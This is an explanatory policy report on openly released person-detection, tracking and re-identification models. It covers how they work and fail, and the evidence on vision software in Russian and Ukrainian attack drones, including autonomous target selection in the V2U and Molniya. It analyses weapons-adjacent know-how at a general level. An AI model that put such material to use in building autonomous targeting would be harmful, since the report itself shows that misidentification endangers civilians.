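# Openly released person-detection and tracking models as dual-use components

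## What person-detection, tracking and re-identification models do, and where they fail

Person detectors, trackers and re-identification models are small computer-vision programs. A detector finds the people in an image, a tracker follows each of them from one video frame to the next, and a re-identification model estimates whether two pictures show the same person. Car makers, rescue teams, shops and city authorities use them routinely. Anyone can download good ones for free and run them offline on a cheap computer. Investigators have found such models in some of the attack drones recovered in Ukraine. The policy question is whether free access to these models makes weapons easier to build and, if so, whether any rule could change that without overburdening everyone else who uses them.

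### Open weights, fine-tuning and dual use

A neural network consists of a fixed design and a long list of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the network on examples. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download and run it, whatever the licence says about use. A downloaded copy works without an account or internet connection, and the developer cannot monitor it or switch it off. This is the main practical difference from a commercial chatbot, whose provider handles every request on its own servers and can refuse it.

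Fine-tuning means training a released model further on new examples so that it can do a new task. A model that already separates people, cars and dogs from their backgrounds needs far fewer examples to learn to pick out ripe tomatoes than an untrained model does. Most of the work is drawing boxes around objects in the example pictures. Ultralytics, the company behind the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of detectors, estimated that this takes up to half a day per 1,000 images (press release, *Ultralytics Launches Its Own Vision-Language Models*, IT Business Net, 2026). The release also announced a product that draws the boxes automatically from a written description.

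A dual-use component is a part with ordinary civilian uses that can also become part of a weapon. Drone motors, batteries and onboard computers (the small commercial computers that run a drone's vision models) are examples. So is a person detector, which outputs only a list of rectangles and does nothing to anyone until somebody connects that list to a machine that acts on it.

### Who chooses the target

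Public debate tends to run together three quite different arrangements, all of which people call "AI drones".

Under remote control, a pilot steers the drone to impact by watching its camera feed, so the drone needs no onboard vision model.

Under terminal guidance, a human still chooses the target, but software steers the last stretch of flight. This is useful because the radio link to the pilot can drop just when precision matters most.

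With autonomous target selection, the weapon selects what to strike. A human may have decided to launch it and set the area and kind of target, but no human picked the particular vehicle or person.

Terminal guidance needs something that can follow a patch of the image that a human has already marked, and a tracker can do that even if it can't recognize what the patch contains. Autonomous selection needs a component that proposes candidate targets, and for human targets that means a person detector or something that does the same job. So a policy aimed at person detectors would mostly affect autonomous selection and might leave terminal guidance almost untouched.

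### The detector: boxes and scores

A person detector receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The software usually shrinks the image first to a standard size, often 640 pixels on the long side. The network then makes many guesses across the image, each with four numbers that define a rectangle, a class label such as "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score is useful for ranking guesses, but it is not strictly a probability, so boxes that score 0.9 are not necessarily right 90% of the time.

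A detector typically draws several overlapping boxes around one pedestrian. Non-maximum suppression, the usual remedy, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the next-highest box remaining. This works well on an uncrowded pavement, but in a crowd it can delete the box for a real person standing half behind another. Some newer detectors learn to give one box per object and skip this step. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, built a detector that can run with or without suppression, and it scored only 0.6 to 0.8 points lower without it.

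Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two boxes overlap, as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. In testing, a detection counts as correct if its IoU with the box a human annotator drew passes a threshold, commonly 0.5.

Detectors are then scored on precision, the share of their boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of the real people that they found. If a street photograph shows ten pedestrians and the detector returns nine boxes, eight of them correct, precision is 8/9, or 89%, and recall is 8/10, or 80%. With a lower confidence threshold, it might return fourteen boxes, nine of them correct, which raises recall to 90% but lowers precision to 64%. Every user of a detector picks a point on this trade-off, and the right point depends on how harmful a miss is compared with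 a false alarm. A rescue team searching a hillside, for example, will accept many false alarms to avoid missing someone.

Each confidence threshold gives only one pair of precision and recall values, so researchers plot precision against recall across all thresholds and take the area under the curve, called average precision. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this over all object classes. On COCO, the standard benchmark of annotated everyday photographs, it also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

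On that measure, the five sizes of YOLO26 score from 40.9 to 57.5. The model that scores 57.5 scores 75.0 when the threshold is fixed at an IoU of 0.5, so much of the shortfall comes from boxes that are on the right object but fit it loosely. The lower score therefore does not mean that the model is wrong four times in ten, and a loose box is good enough for a car that has to brake for a pedestrian.

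Size and speed matter as much as accuracy in determining who can use these models. The smallest YOLO26 has 2.4 million parameters, against billions for a typical large language model, and processes an image in 38.9 milliseconds on an ordinary server processor, or about 25 images a second without a graphics chip. The largest has 55.7 million parameters and processes about two images a second on the same processor, or roughly 85 on a data-centre graphics chip several years old. Ultralytics lists YOLO26 as its latest release and has announced a successor, YOLO27.

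### The tracker: keeping each identity

A detector processes each frame independently, so it can report eleven people in one frame and eleven in the next without indicating who is who. A tracker links detections of the same person across frames. The most common kind is a fairly simple piece of software built around a detector, and it repeats a short cycle for each frame.

A tracker begins by predicting where each person it is already following will be in the next frame. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) found that the leading trackers on the main pedestrian benchmarks still do this with a Kalman filter, a method from the 1960s, and assume that everyone keeps moving at constant speed in a straight line. The tracker then computes the overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU), between every predicted box and every newly detected box, and chooses the set of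 pairings with the greatest total overlap. A detection that matches an existing track takes that track's number, and one that matches nothing starts a new track. A track that goes unmatched for long enough ends.

Suppose a pedestrian's box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and moves 20 pixels sideways between two frames. The old and new boxes overlap by 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 16,000 = 24,000, so their IoU is 16,000/24,000, or 0.67. No other pedestrian's box overlaps the old one nearly as much, so the tracker keeps the identity. Once the filter has estimated the steady drift of 20 pixels a frame, the predicted box lands almost exactly on the new one. If the pedestrian suddenly stops, the prediction is off by 20 pixels and the IoU falls back to 0.67, which is still enough for a match.

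If the pedestrian's box is only 18 pixels wide, the same 20-pixel camera jolt leaves no overlap between the old and new boxes, so the IoU is zero and matching by overlap fails. Camera shake moves near and distant figures by about the same number of pixels, so it disrupts matching most when the figures are small. Trackers can estimate and subtract the camera's movement, which according to the survey adds 1.0% to 1.5% to the main score on a benchmark with moving cameras.

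The characteristic error of tracking models is the identity switch. When two people cross and one hides the other for half a second, the tracker may swap their ID numbers. A system that counts shoppers would still get the right total, but in terminal guidance the same error would redirect the weapon from the target a human chose to someone else. Terminal guidance can therefore accidentally become something close to autonomous target selection.

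The usual scores weigh identity switches very differently, so it helps to know which one a vendor is quoting. Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) adds up missed people, false boxes and identity switches, divides by the number of true boxes, and subtracts the result from one. IDF1 measures how consistently each person keeps one identity through the whole video. According to *Beyond the Image Plane* (2026), MOTA therefore emphasises detection coverage, while IDF1 emphasises keeping identities consistent. If a tracker detects ten people perfectly for 100 frames but swaps the numbers of two of them halfway through, there are 1,000 true boxes and two switches, so MOTA is 99.8%. Those two people carry the wrong number for 50 frames each, or 100 boxes in all, so IDF1 is 90%. A third score, higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA), combines detection and association in one figure and is now the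 main score in most papers.

Current results come mainly from two collections of street video. MOT17 has urban scenes filmed by fixed and moving cameras, and MOT20 has crowds of more than 200 pedestrians per frame, according to *NOOUGAT* (2025). On MOT17, *FC-Track* (2026) reports a HOTA of 66.95 and an IDF1 of 82.81, with 837 identity switches over the test videos. On the denser MOT20, it reports 65.67 and 80.90. The system it improves on had a HOTA of 66.94 on MOT17, so the gain was only 0.01 points, and progress on this benchmark has become very slow, at least for classic trackers.

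Researchers have also built trackers on the kind of general multimodal models that underlie chatbots. *AR-MOT* (2026) took this approach and reached an IDF1 of 60.7 on MOT17, about 22 points below *FC-Track*. It attributes the gap mainly to the very small people in those videos, which the general model's image encoder handles badly. On videos of group dancing, where the people appear larger, it roughly matched a standard tracker.

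### Re-identification: the same person on another camera

A tracker loses a person who leaves the camera's view. Re-identification models are meant to recognize the person when they reappear, on the same camera or a different one. They start from the detector's output, a cropped image of one person.

*Person Re-ID in 2025* (Balasubramanian, 2026) describes the standard formulation of re-identification. A network turns each cropped image of a person into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that represents a position in an abstract space. Training moves images of the same person closer together in that space and images of different people farther apart. An operator then supplies a query image, and the software ranks every image in a stored gallery by the distance between its vector and the query's, nearest first.

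Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the top picture shows the same person. Rank-5 accuracy is the share for which at least one of the first five pictures does. Researchers also report mAP, which in this setting is higher when all the pictures of the right person appear near the top. It is usually lower than rank-1 accuracy.

Re-identification links pictures to each other without naming anyone. The models rely heavily on clothing, bags and build, and mostly not on faces, which are often too small or turned away. They sort the gallery by distance from the query image, so some picture always comes first. Standard tests guarantee that the person in the query is somewhere in the gallery, but in real use that person may never have walked past the second camera. The software would still rank a stranger first, and only a well-chosen cut-off on distance would stop an operator from accepting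 the match.

Re-identification models score very high when they are tested on the same dataset they were trained on. The standard benchmark, Market-1501, has 32,668 images of 1,501 people from six cameras on a university campus, and 3,368 test queries, according to *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025). *DiffReID* (2026) reports a rank-1 accuracy of 96.1% on it, which means the top match was wrong for about 130 queries. It also reports 91.2% on MSMT17, a harder dataset with 4,101 people and 15 indoor and outdoor cameras, and 92.4% on DukeMTMC, which its makers have since withdrawn.

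### Where the scores fall

In all of those results, the test pictures come from the same cameras as the training pictures, or at least from the same kind of scene, which is rarely true in real use.

**Unfamiliar cameras.** *DiffReID* also reported that its model's rank-1 accuracy fell from 91.2% to 51.5% when it was trained only on Market-1501 and tested on MSMT17. *Multi-Grained Vision-Language Alignment for Domain Generalized Person Re-Identification* (2026) independently measured a similar drop with a different model, which scored 89.0% when trained on MSMT17 itself, 56.8% when trained on Market-1501, and 63.1% when trained on three other datasets together. Adding datasets recovered only about six points, less than a fifth of the gap.

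Re-identification models that were not designed to generalize to new datasets do much worse on them than models that were. Balasubramanian tested 11 models on 9 datasets, and one small model with 2.5 million parameters scored an mAP of 83.6% on Market-1501 but 3.4% on MSMT17. He attributes the drop to overfitting to the peculiarities of one campus. A much larger model, tuned on MSMT17, scored 50.6% on Market-1501 but only 7.9% on photographs of celebrities, who change outfits between pictures.

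The direction of transfer also matters. *DiffReID* scored 82.5% when trained on the varied MSMT17 and tested on the easier Market-1501. A buyer who is told that a product "generalises" learns very little without knowing what data it was trained and tested on.

Small figures cause errors in detection first. The largest YOLO26 model scores 73.3 on objects that COCO classes as large and 41.8 on small ones, and the second-smallest scores 65.8 and 29.5. These scores cover all 80 object classes, not just people, and come from ordinary photographs taken mostly from the ground, so they show how size affects accuracy but don't directly measure aerial performance. The same mechanism applies to aerial video, though. A person 40 pixels wide in a frame 3,840 pixels across is under 7 pixels wide once the software has shrunk the frame to 640, which leaves little detail to distinguish a person from a fence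 post.

*The P-DESTRE* (2020), an early drone dataset, tested standard methods on ground and drone footage and found that detection, tracking and search for a known person all performed worse on the drone footage, but re-identification held up. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of ten years of research on aerial footage, suggests that re-identification may lose the least performance of these tasks when moving from ground to aerial footage.

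Later and larger tests suggest that finding is too optimistic. For *AG-VPReID*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) filmed 6,632 people on a campus over 20 days, using drones at heights of 15 to 120 metres together with fixed and wearable cameras. Rank-1 accuracy was 91.5% for matching people in the same clothes between ground cameras, but 71.9% for matching drone footage to ground footage. Height accounted for most of the loss: accuracy was 80.7% at 15 metres, 79.0% at 30, 67.6% at 80 and 53.0% at 120. The smallest images of people in the drone footage were 18 by 37 pixels, about a thirtieth of the area of the pedestrian in the worked example above.

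The apparent conflict with the 2020 result probably arises because the drones in the earlier dataset flew at only five to six metres, where the view is similar to that of a wall-mounted security camera.

Clothing is the other weak point. In the *AG-VPReID* tests, a change of clothes lowered accuracy by 7.9 points between ground cameras and by a further 6.1 points, to 65.8%, when one of the cameras was in the air. The researchers had blurred their footage to hide faces, so the models could not rely on faces instead.

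Accuracy figures from different datasets are not directly comparable, so no single figure is "the accuracy at 15 metres". *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026) reports 36.0% at 10 metres and 15.9% at 15 metres for its own air-to-ground test, far below what Nguyen and colleagues found at the same height. Nguyen and colleagues matched whole video clips, shot partly with very high-resolution cameras, and used a model trained on footage from the same campus. Accuracy fell with height in both tests. *Scale-Aware Vision-Language Adaptation for Extreme Far-Distance Video Person Re-identification* (2026) reports that strong detection and re-identification models "can collapse" on DetReIDX, a test built for extreme distance.

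**Occlusion.** There is less evidence on how models handle partly hidden people, because few tests isolate occlusion. *FC-Track* scores only about a point lower on MOT20, where crowds constantly hide people, than on MOT17. This probably understates the effect of occlusion, because MOT20's mostly fixed cameras make the rest of the job easier. DanceTrack, a set of 100 group dance videos, combines occlusion with near-identical costumes and constant crossing, and *Beyond the Image Plane* identifies those features as what makes association hard. In re-identification, Balasubramanian's strongest model scored 66.2% mAP on its training dataset and 13.9% on one that concentrates severe occlusion, drastic lighting changes and odd viewpoints. That second dataset also deliberately shows people in modest dress, which hides many of the clothing cues such models rely on, so it is unclear how much of the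 drop is due to occlusion alone.

Benchmark scores are therefore roughly an upper limit on how well a model will perform in use. A developer can recover some of the lost accuracy by training on images from the actual setting, which is one reason control over data is discussed later as a possible means of governance.

### "Person" is a visual class

Annotators drew a box around each human figure in the detectors' training photographs and gave every box the same label, "person". Detectors therefore apply that label to whatever looks like those figures, including soldiers, farmers, nurses, children and, quite often, shop mannequins.

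The law of war protects people according to distinctions that a person detector's label does not record. Civilians are protected from attack unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in hostilities. Medics are protected even though they wear uniform. A fighter who surrenders, or who is wounded and helpless, becomes protected at that moment. A person detector returns the same label for a soldier before and after he drops his rifle and raises his hands, although his legal status has changed.

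A developer could train a model on narrower classes, such as "person in uniform" or "person with a rifle", but these still describe only appearance. Farmers in many war zones carry rifles, and many fighters wear no uniform. Narrower labels may correlate with legal status in one place and hardly at all elsewhere, much as a re-identification model tuned to one campus fails on another. Legal status also often depends on what a person did an hour ago or intends to do next, which a single image can't show.

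### The base rate

Even if a classifier flagged 90% of fighters and wrongly flagged only 5% of everyone else, the chance that a flagged person is a fighter would depend on how common fighters are among the people scanned. Many people would call such a classifier "90 to 95% accurate" and assume that a flagged person is very probably a fighter.

Consider a model that flags 90% of fighters and 5% of civilians, used on a road where 200 people pass in a day, 4 of them fighters. On average it flags 3.6 fighters and 9.8 civilians, so about 73% of the people it flags are civilians.

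Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic of the classifier. The result follows from the base rate, the share of fighters among the people who pass, which is 2% here. In general the share of flagged people who are fighters equals

(0.90 × base rate) / (0.90 × base rate + 0.05 × (1 − base rate)).

If half of the 200 were fighters, the same software would flag 90 fighters and 5 others, and 95% of its flags would be right. A test on pictures split evenly between fighters and others would therefore give a high figure that is almost no guide to the share of flags that would be right on the road.

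To make nine flags in ten correct on that road, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%, or one wrong flag for every 490 civilians. It would have to stay there in fog, at dusk, with unfamiliar clothing and from an unfamiliar height, the conditions in which the measured scores above drop by tens of points. Tracking the same person over a hundred frames reduces errors less than a hundred independent checks would, because the frames tend to share the same mistakes. If a man's shovel looks like a rifle in the first frame, it probably does in most of the others.

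The 90% and 5% are invented for the example and are arguably generous, since standard person detectors do not try to distinguish fighters from civilians at all. Where fighters are rare among the people in view, as they are in most places where civilians live, most of the people flagged as fighters will be civilians unless the classifier is extremely accurate. For the same reason, a shop's "suspicious behaviour" alarm mostly picks out innocent customers, though a false alarm there leads only to an awkward conversation.

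### What people use them for

These models have many ordinary uses. Driver-assistance systems brake for pedestrians, transport operators count passengers on platforms, retailers study how customers move through a shop, and rescue teams search drone footage for missing walkers. In most of these uses, a person looks at the output before anything irreversible happens, or a false alarm does little harm. Researchers also use the models to prepare data. Nguyen and colleagues used an off-the-shelf Ultralytics detector, YOLOv8x, to extract the people from 240 hours of video before human annotators worked out who was who.

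Some detection models are used to reduce the harm that weapons cause. In *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance*, Harvey and LeBrun describe a detector for the 9N235 and 9N210, two almost identical cluster submunitions used heavily in Ukraine. Because of a design flaw, they often fail to explode on landing and lie in fields and yards until someone disturbs them. Harvey runs VFRAME, which builds vision tools for human-rights and humanitarian investigators, and LeBrun works at Tech 4 Tracing, an arms-control non-profit.

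Only a few hundred usable photographs existed online, which was too few. The team took about 200 photographs of a real submunition with the explosive removed, built an accurate 3D model from them, and rendered more than 10,000 artificial training images with varied light, dirt and damage. They also printed plastic replicas and photographed them outdoors, for instance covered in mud in a wet forest.

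On a test set of 2,099 examples, the detector found 2,076, missed 23 and raised 63 false alarms. Its recall was therefore 98.9% and its precision 97.1%, giving an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.98. Harvey and LeBrun acknowledge that nobody outside the project can inspect the test set, and they warn that without shared benchmarks developers can too easily claim high success rates. Only 44 of the test examples came from social media, and many showed replicas. They also set the detector to ignore badly broken pieces, since a bare metal tube looks like any other tube. This is sensible for an investigator searching millions of online images, but a drawback for a deminer on foot, who would want to know about broken pieces too.

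The base rate helps here, though it usually doesn't. An investigator reviews each flagged image, so 63 false alarms take a few minutes to check. The project next planned to adapt the detector for drones, with support from the European Commission.

VFRAME trained its detector with the published design and training software of YOLOv5, an earlier Ultralytics release, but did not start from the published weights. A rule that covered only the release of trained weights would not have affected this work.

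The number of people who use these models is hard to establish. Ultralytics reports over 250 million downloads in its undated responsible-use policy. Its press release of 2 December 2026, in IT Business Net, reports more than 358 million downloads of its Python package and over 4.6 billion uses a day, but doesn't define a use. The *ultralytics* page on pepy.tech, an independent counter, shows 230.4 million downloads from the main public Python repository, 5.1 million of them in the latest 30 days. The company may also be counting other channels. These download counts don't measure the number of people, and the pepy.tech count includes automated systems that download a new copy each time a programmer tests a change. The number of people is certainly much smaller, but it is still large, and no one has a list of them.

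## Recorded uses in the war in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine fly attack drones that run vision software on board. Public information about this software comes from investigators who take apart drones that crashed without exploding, people who build and fly the drones, and analysts who infer what the software does from the hardware and footage. The reliability of a claim depends mostly on which of these sources it came from.

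### How anyone knows what a drone was looking for

Investigators sometimes copy the software off a recovered drone and read it, which provides the best evidence available. An ordinary detector can return only the classes of object its developers gave it, so a list of classes on the drone's computer shows what the detector could look for.

Makers, soldiers and ministries also describe their own systems. They are in a position to know how the systems work, but their accounts may be biased because they are selling products or fighting a war.

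Often neither kind of evidence exists, so analysts infer what the software does from a computer powerful enough to run vision models, a missing radio antenna, or the way the drone flew. These inferences can be quite reliable about whether a human was in control, but they are much less reliable about what the software recognises.

### The V2U

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the V2U, a Russian attack drone then in use on the Sumy front. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quoted the agency's main claim, that the drone can "autonomously search for and select targets". The agency had found a Jetson Orin inside, a small Nvidia computer made for robots and smart cameras.

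That computer may also help the drone navigate, so its presence doesn't prove that the drone selects targets. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the agency thought the drone could compare its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground, which would let it navigate without satellite signals. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* said target selection depended on whether the models "have been effectively trained", and warned that the agency's assessment probably left out a lot of nuance.

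Later wrecks gave better evidence of whether operators could control the drones. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 review by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that the V2Us Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile-network modems, through which an operator could have intervened. Those intercepted that October and November had no modem or other outside link. Nobody can steer such a drone after launch, but it could still be flying to fixed coordinates without recognising anything on the way.

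CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a cluster of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. CSIS attributes this decision to the software, but the drones still carried modems in the summer of 2025, so an operator may have redirected them. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), an article in the drone trade press, adds that on some V2U flights a person picked the objective and the software handled only the last stretch. The incident is therefore only suggestive evidence that the software made the decision.

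#### Does the V2U run YOLOv5?

CSIS makes the most specific claim about an openly released model in any of these weapons, writing that the V2U "reportedly" runs a trained YOLOv5 network. YOLOv5 is the earlier Ultralytics release whose design VFRAME used to find unexploded cluster munitions.

CSIS writes that the network recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". This is puzzling, because a YOLO model gives every box a class label and can't use motion, since it processes each frame on its own.

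CSIS may be using "semantic" loosely, to mean that the network, like every detector, matches appearances without understanding what a thing is or whose side it is on. The V2U may also pair its detector with a tracker, which would explain the motion. Or CSIS may have mistakenly carried over the wording from its almost identical description of another Russian drone, the Molniya, which the wording fits much better. The YOLOv5 report may also be wrong.

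The detector-plus-tracker explanation seems the most likely. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that follows the war daily, describes a Russian drone that detects, classifies and selects targets. It does not name the drone, but the coloured wings, Jetson computer and petrol-engined version it describes all match the V2U. The V2U therefore probably classifies targets on board.

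The report that the V2U uses YOLOv5 is plausible but unconfirmed. The Institute for the Study of War did not name the network, and neither did Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026), a summary of the Russian cases by a Ukrainian defence news site. CSIS mentions that analysts studied software recovered from V2Us, but only to explain that a cargo version is in development, and it does not connect the YOLOv5 report to that analysis.

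Even if it is right, "trained" doesn't specify whether the Russian developers started from the published weights or used only the published design and training software, as VFRAME did. Ultralytics trained the standard weights on COCO, which has classes for people, cars and trucks but none for fuel depots or power stations. If the V2U recognises infrastructure, somebody trained it on other pictures.

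### The Molniya and the Zaporizhzhia strike

Russian volunteers designed the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, in garages, and the state then paid for mass production. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 launches of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the Lancet, a more expensive Russian attack drone.

Every mass-produced Molniya has some vision software. As CSIS describes it, an operator marks a target, and the software then follows a moving object that stands out from its background, even if the radio link drops. The software provides terminal guidance with a tracker and no detector, and it does not classify objects, so it cannot tell a tank from a person. CSIS does not specify whether this description comes from recovered software or from the developers' accounts. If it is correct, the most common vision software on Russian attack drones does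 not depend on openly released person detectors.

Soon after CSIS published, Russia began testing a more ambitious system on the same airframe, the Molniya. Ukrainian officials date the first trials over the city of Zaporizhzhia to May 2026. In early July, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Molniya carrying a camera and a computer but no control antenna had hit a Ukrainian facility. He inferred that the drone was navigating and targeting without an operator. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* notes that this combination of equipment had previously appeared only on the V2U.

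On 6 July a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published an investigation in August that drew on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage from this and other strikes. Several outlets have retold its findings.

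*NYT* (2026), by the independent Russian news site Meduza, gives the fullest list of the investigators' reasons for calling the drones autonomous. Investigators found that the drones carried cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone that killed the three was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so experts could examine its terrain images and code, which they said showed what kinds of target it had learned to recognise and attack.

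Only the code bears directly on target selection. The other evidence supports little more than autonomous navigation. A silent drone with no antenna may just be following a fixed route. DroneXL acknowledges this but argues that such a drone would not need a Jetson. However, matching the stored terrain images against the camera's view takes a computer of that kind.

The retellings differ on what the code named:

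- Militarnyi reports categories that included petrol station infrastructure, and considers propane tanks the likely target.
- The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) has the system "reportedly" trained on propane tanks.
- Meduza offers propane tanks as an example of what the drone might pick.

All of these accounts rely on the same New York Times investigation, so their agreement adds little evidence. The software could almost certainly recognise parts of a petrol station, and probably propane tanks. None of the accounts reports that it had a class for people.

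The evidence has gaps. Ukrainian specialists read the code, but no outsider has published it. Reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product, but Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. Ukraine also has an obvious interest in the story. However, someone making up a story about a killer robot would probably have had it targeting people, so the fuel tanks make the account more believable.

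#### Was it autonomous target selection?

Whether the software chose the target depends on what counts as the target. According to The Insider, the operators sent the drone to a specific petrol station. If the target was the tank, the software chose it. If the target was the station, a human chose it and the software chose only where to hit it. The modernised Lancet reportedly does something similar when it aims for a weak point on a vehicle that an operator has picked.

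DroneXL quotes a Ukrainian aviation specialist, Vadym Kushnikov, who described the weapon as a preprogrammed tool trained in simulation to hunt specific objects. His description seems about right, and is less futuristic than most of the headlines. In ordinary terminal guidance, the pilot who marks a target sees the scene, including anyone standing in it. With this weapon, the last human decision came before launch, and no video reached an operator afterwards.

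The three people died because the drone missed its target. It failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall, and exploded near people sheltering there. No person detector is known to have been involved. A weapon that recognises only fuel tanks also cannot detect people next to them.

Local air defence officials told the New York Times that the autonomous tests had concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, and said they did not know why. The city's acting mayor counted 54 drone hits on petrol stations in the 24 days to 27 July. Nobody has published how many of those drones selected their targets autonomously.

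### Other Russian weapons

Ukrainian investigators have found the Jetson Orin in other Russian weapons, but the evidence in these cases covers only the hardware. One is a June 2025 variant of the Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design. Militarnyi describes its computer as serving "terminal guidance or automatic target selection", without establishing which. Another is a new cruise missile, the S-71M Monochrome. The announcement, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026), states only that the component "may indicate" that the missile uses AI. Some coverage omitted this appropriate caution.

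In an interview, a Lancet operator said he can switch on a feature he called "Ira" for the final approach, including against moving armoured vehicles. CSIS found a product called IRRA in descriptions of civilian drones from the same manufacturer, ZALA Aero. On those drones, the software looks for fires, floods and faults in energy installations. CSIS concludes that the two are the same software. If so, a civilian vision product went straight into a weapon, but the only evidence for the link is the similarity of the two names and one operator's account.

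CSIS is more sceptical about the Lancet's autonomy. ZALA has credited the Lancet with hitting fast naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's than an algorithm's.

### Ukraine's use of open vision models

Almost all the evidence from the Ukrainian side comes from makers and users. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. A key finding is that Ukrainian engineers increasingly build on open-source software and existing computer vision models because this is quick and cheap. The approach suits drones that are meant to be lost, since a custom system would rarely repay its cost.

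This finding is the clearest published statement that open vision models contribute to weapons in this war, but it does not identify a specific model. It also does not distinguish released weights from open-source code, such as image-processing libraries, which contain many routines that use no trained model.

CSIS also found companies training small models on small sets of pictures gathered from their own operations, social media or the Ministry of Defence. A New York Times report, which a website reposted in January 2026 as *Ukranian Drones*, instead seems to describe proprietary software trained on large data sets, often running on hobbyist computers. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can train an open design privately and sell the result as a closed product, and the size of the data sets probably varies from company to company.

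#### Numbers and success rates

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

According to the best-known figure from the CSIS report, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS presents this as a finding from its research with officials and manufacturers, but the summary does not cite a trial or give the number of flights or the type of target.

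The reported rise in success rate from 10–20% to 70–80% also fits poorly with the sentence that introduces it, which describes strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed. The rise is 3.5 to 4 times if the starting rate was 20%, but seven to eight times if it was 10%. CSIS adds that a mission now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine, which implies an earlier success rate of about 11 to 12%, near the bottom of the old range. The claims are consistent with a large improvement but differ on its size.

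"Hit" is also used loosely here. CSIS notes that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point. The gain comes from navigation that survives jamming, so it is not evidence of how well the software tells one object from another.

#### Locking on to what a pilot has marked

Terminal guidance modules are the best-documented products. Underdog, a small module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, attaches to other makers' drones. The pilot flies almost to the target, places a cursor on it and hands control to the module. A New York Times reporter watched a test in which an unarmed drone chased a car around farm tracks for half an hour, and the driver could not escape it. The car was alone, in daylight, with nothing in the way, and the reporter noted that such conditions are rare in war.

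According to *Ukranian Drones*, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 of these modules by the end of 2025. The early hits listed on the company's notice board were against artillery pieces, trucks, mobile radars and a tank.

Bumblebee, a complete drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, works similarly for the pilot. According to a pamphlet from its maker, it had flown more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025. In the attack the report describes, jammers had already defeated two attempts with ordinary drones. Two Ukrainian soldiers then chose a warehouse where they believed a Russian drone team was hiding, and locked the Bumblebee onto it. The drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit the wall.

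In both cases a human picked the target, so the software would need no person detector even to pursue a person.

#### Recognising equipment and personnel

In *Smart weapons*, an undated statement that appears to be from 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision and that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants computer vision on every drone at the front and insists that a human operator makes the final decision on what to attack.

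In the same statement, the ministry writes that neural networks find enemy "equipment and personnel", which is the clearest confirmation that either army uses software to detect people. The ministry also describes Avengers Labs, a platform where companies can train models on 5 million annotated battlefield frames, whose targets include infantry as well as tanks, artillery and aircraft.

The only accuracy figure the ministry gives is that Avengers detects 70% of the enemy equipment visible in video. This is recall, as described in the previous section. The ministry gives no precision, so the number of false alarms is unknown, and it gives no figure for detecting people. The 70% also describes software that scans video streams in Ukraine's battlefield information system, where people look at the results, so it doesn't show how well a model on board a drone would perform.

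### Ukrainian tests without a human choice

Some Ukrainian developers have automated more than target lock-on. The founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, told the New York Times that his firm had trained software to find, identify and hit a stationary target, such as an oil storage tank, without a pilot. Investigators later reported that the Zaporizhzhia Molniya worked in a similar way and had a similar target.

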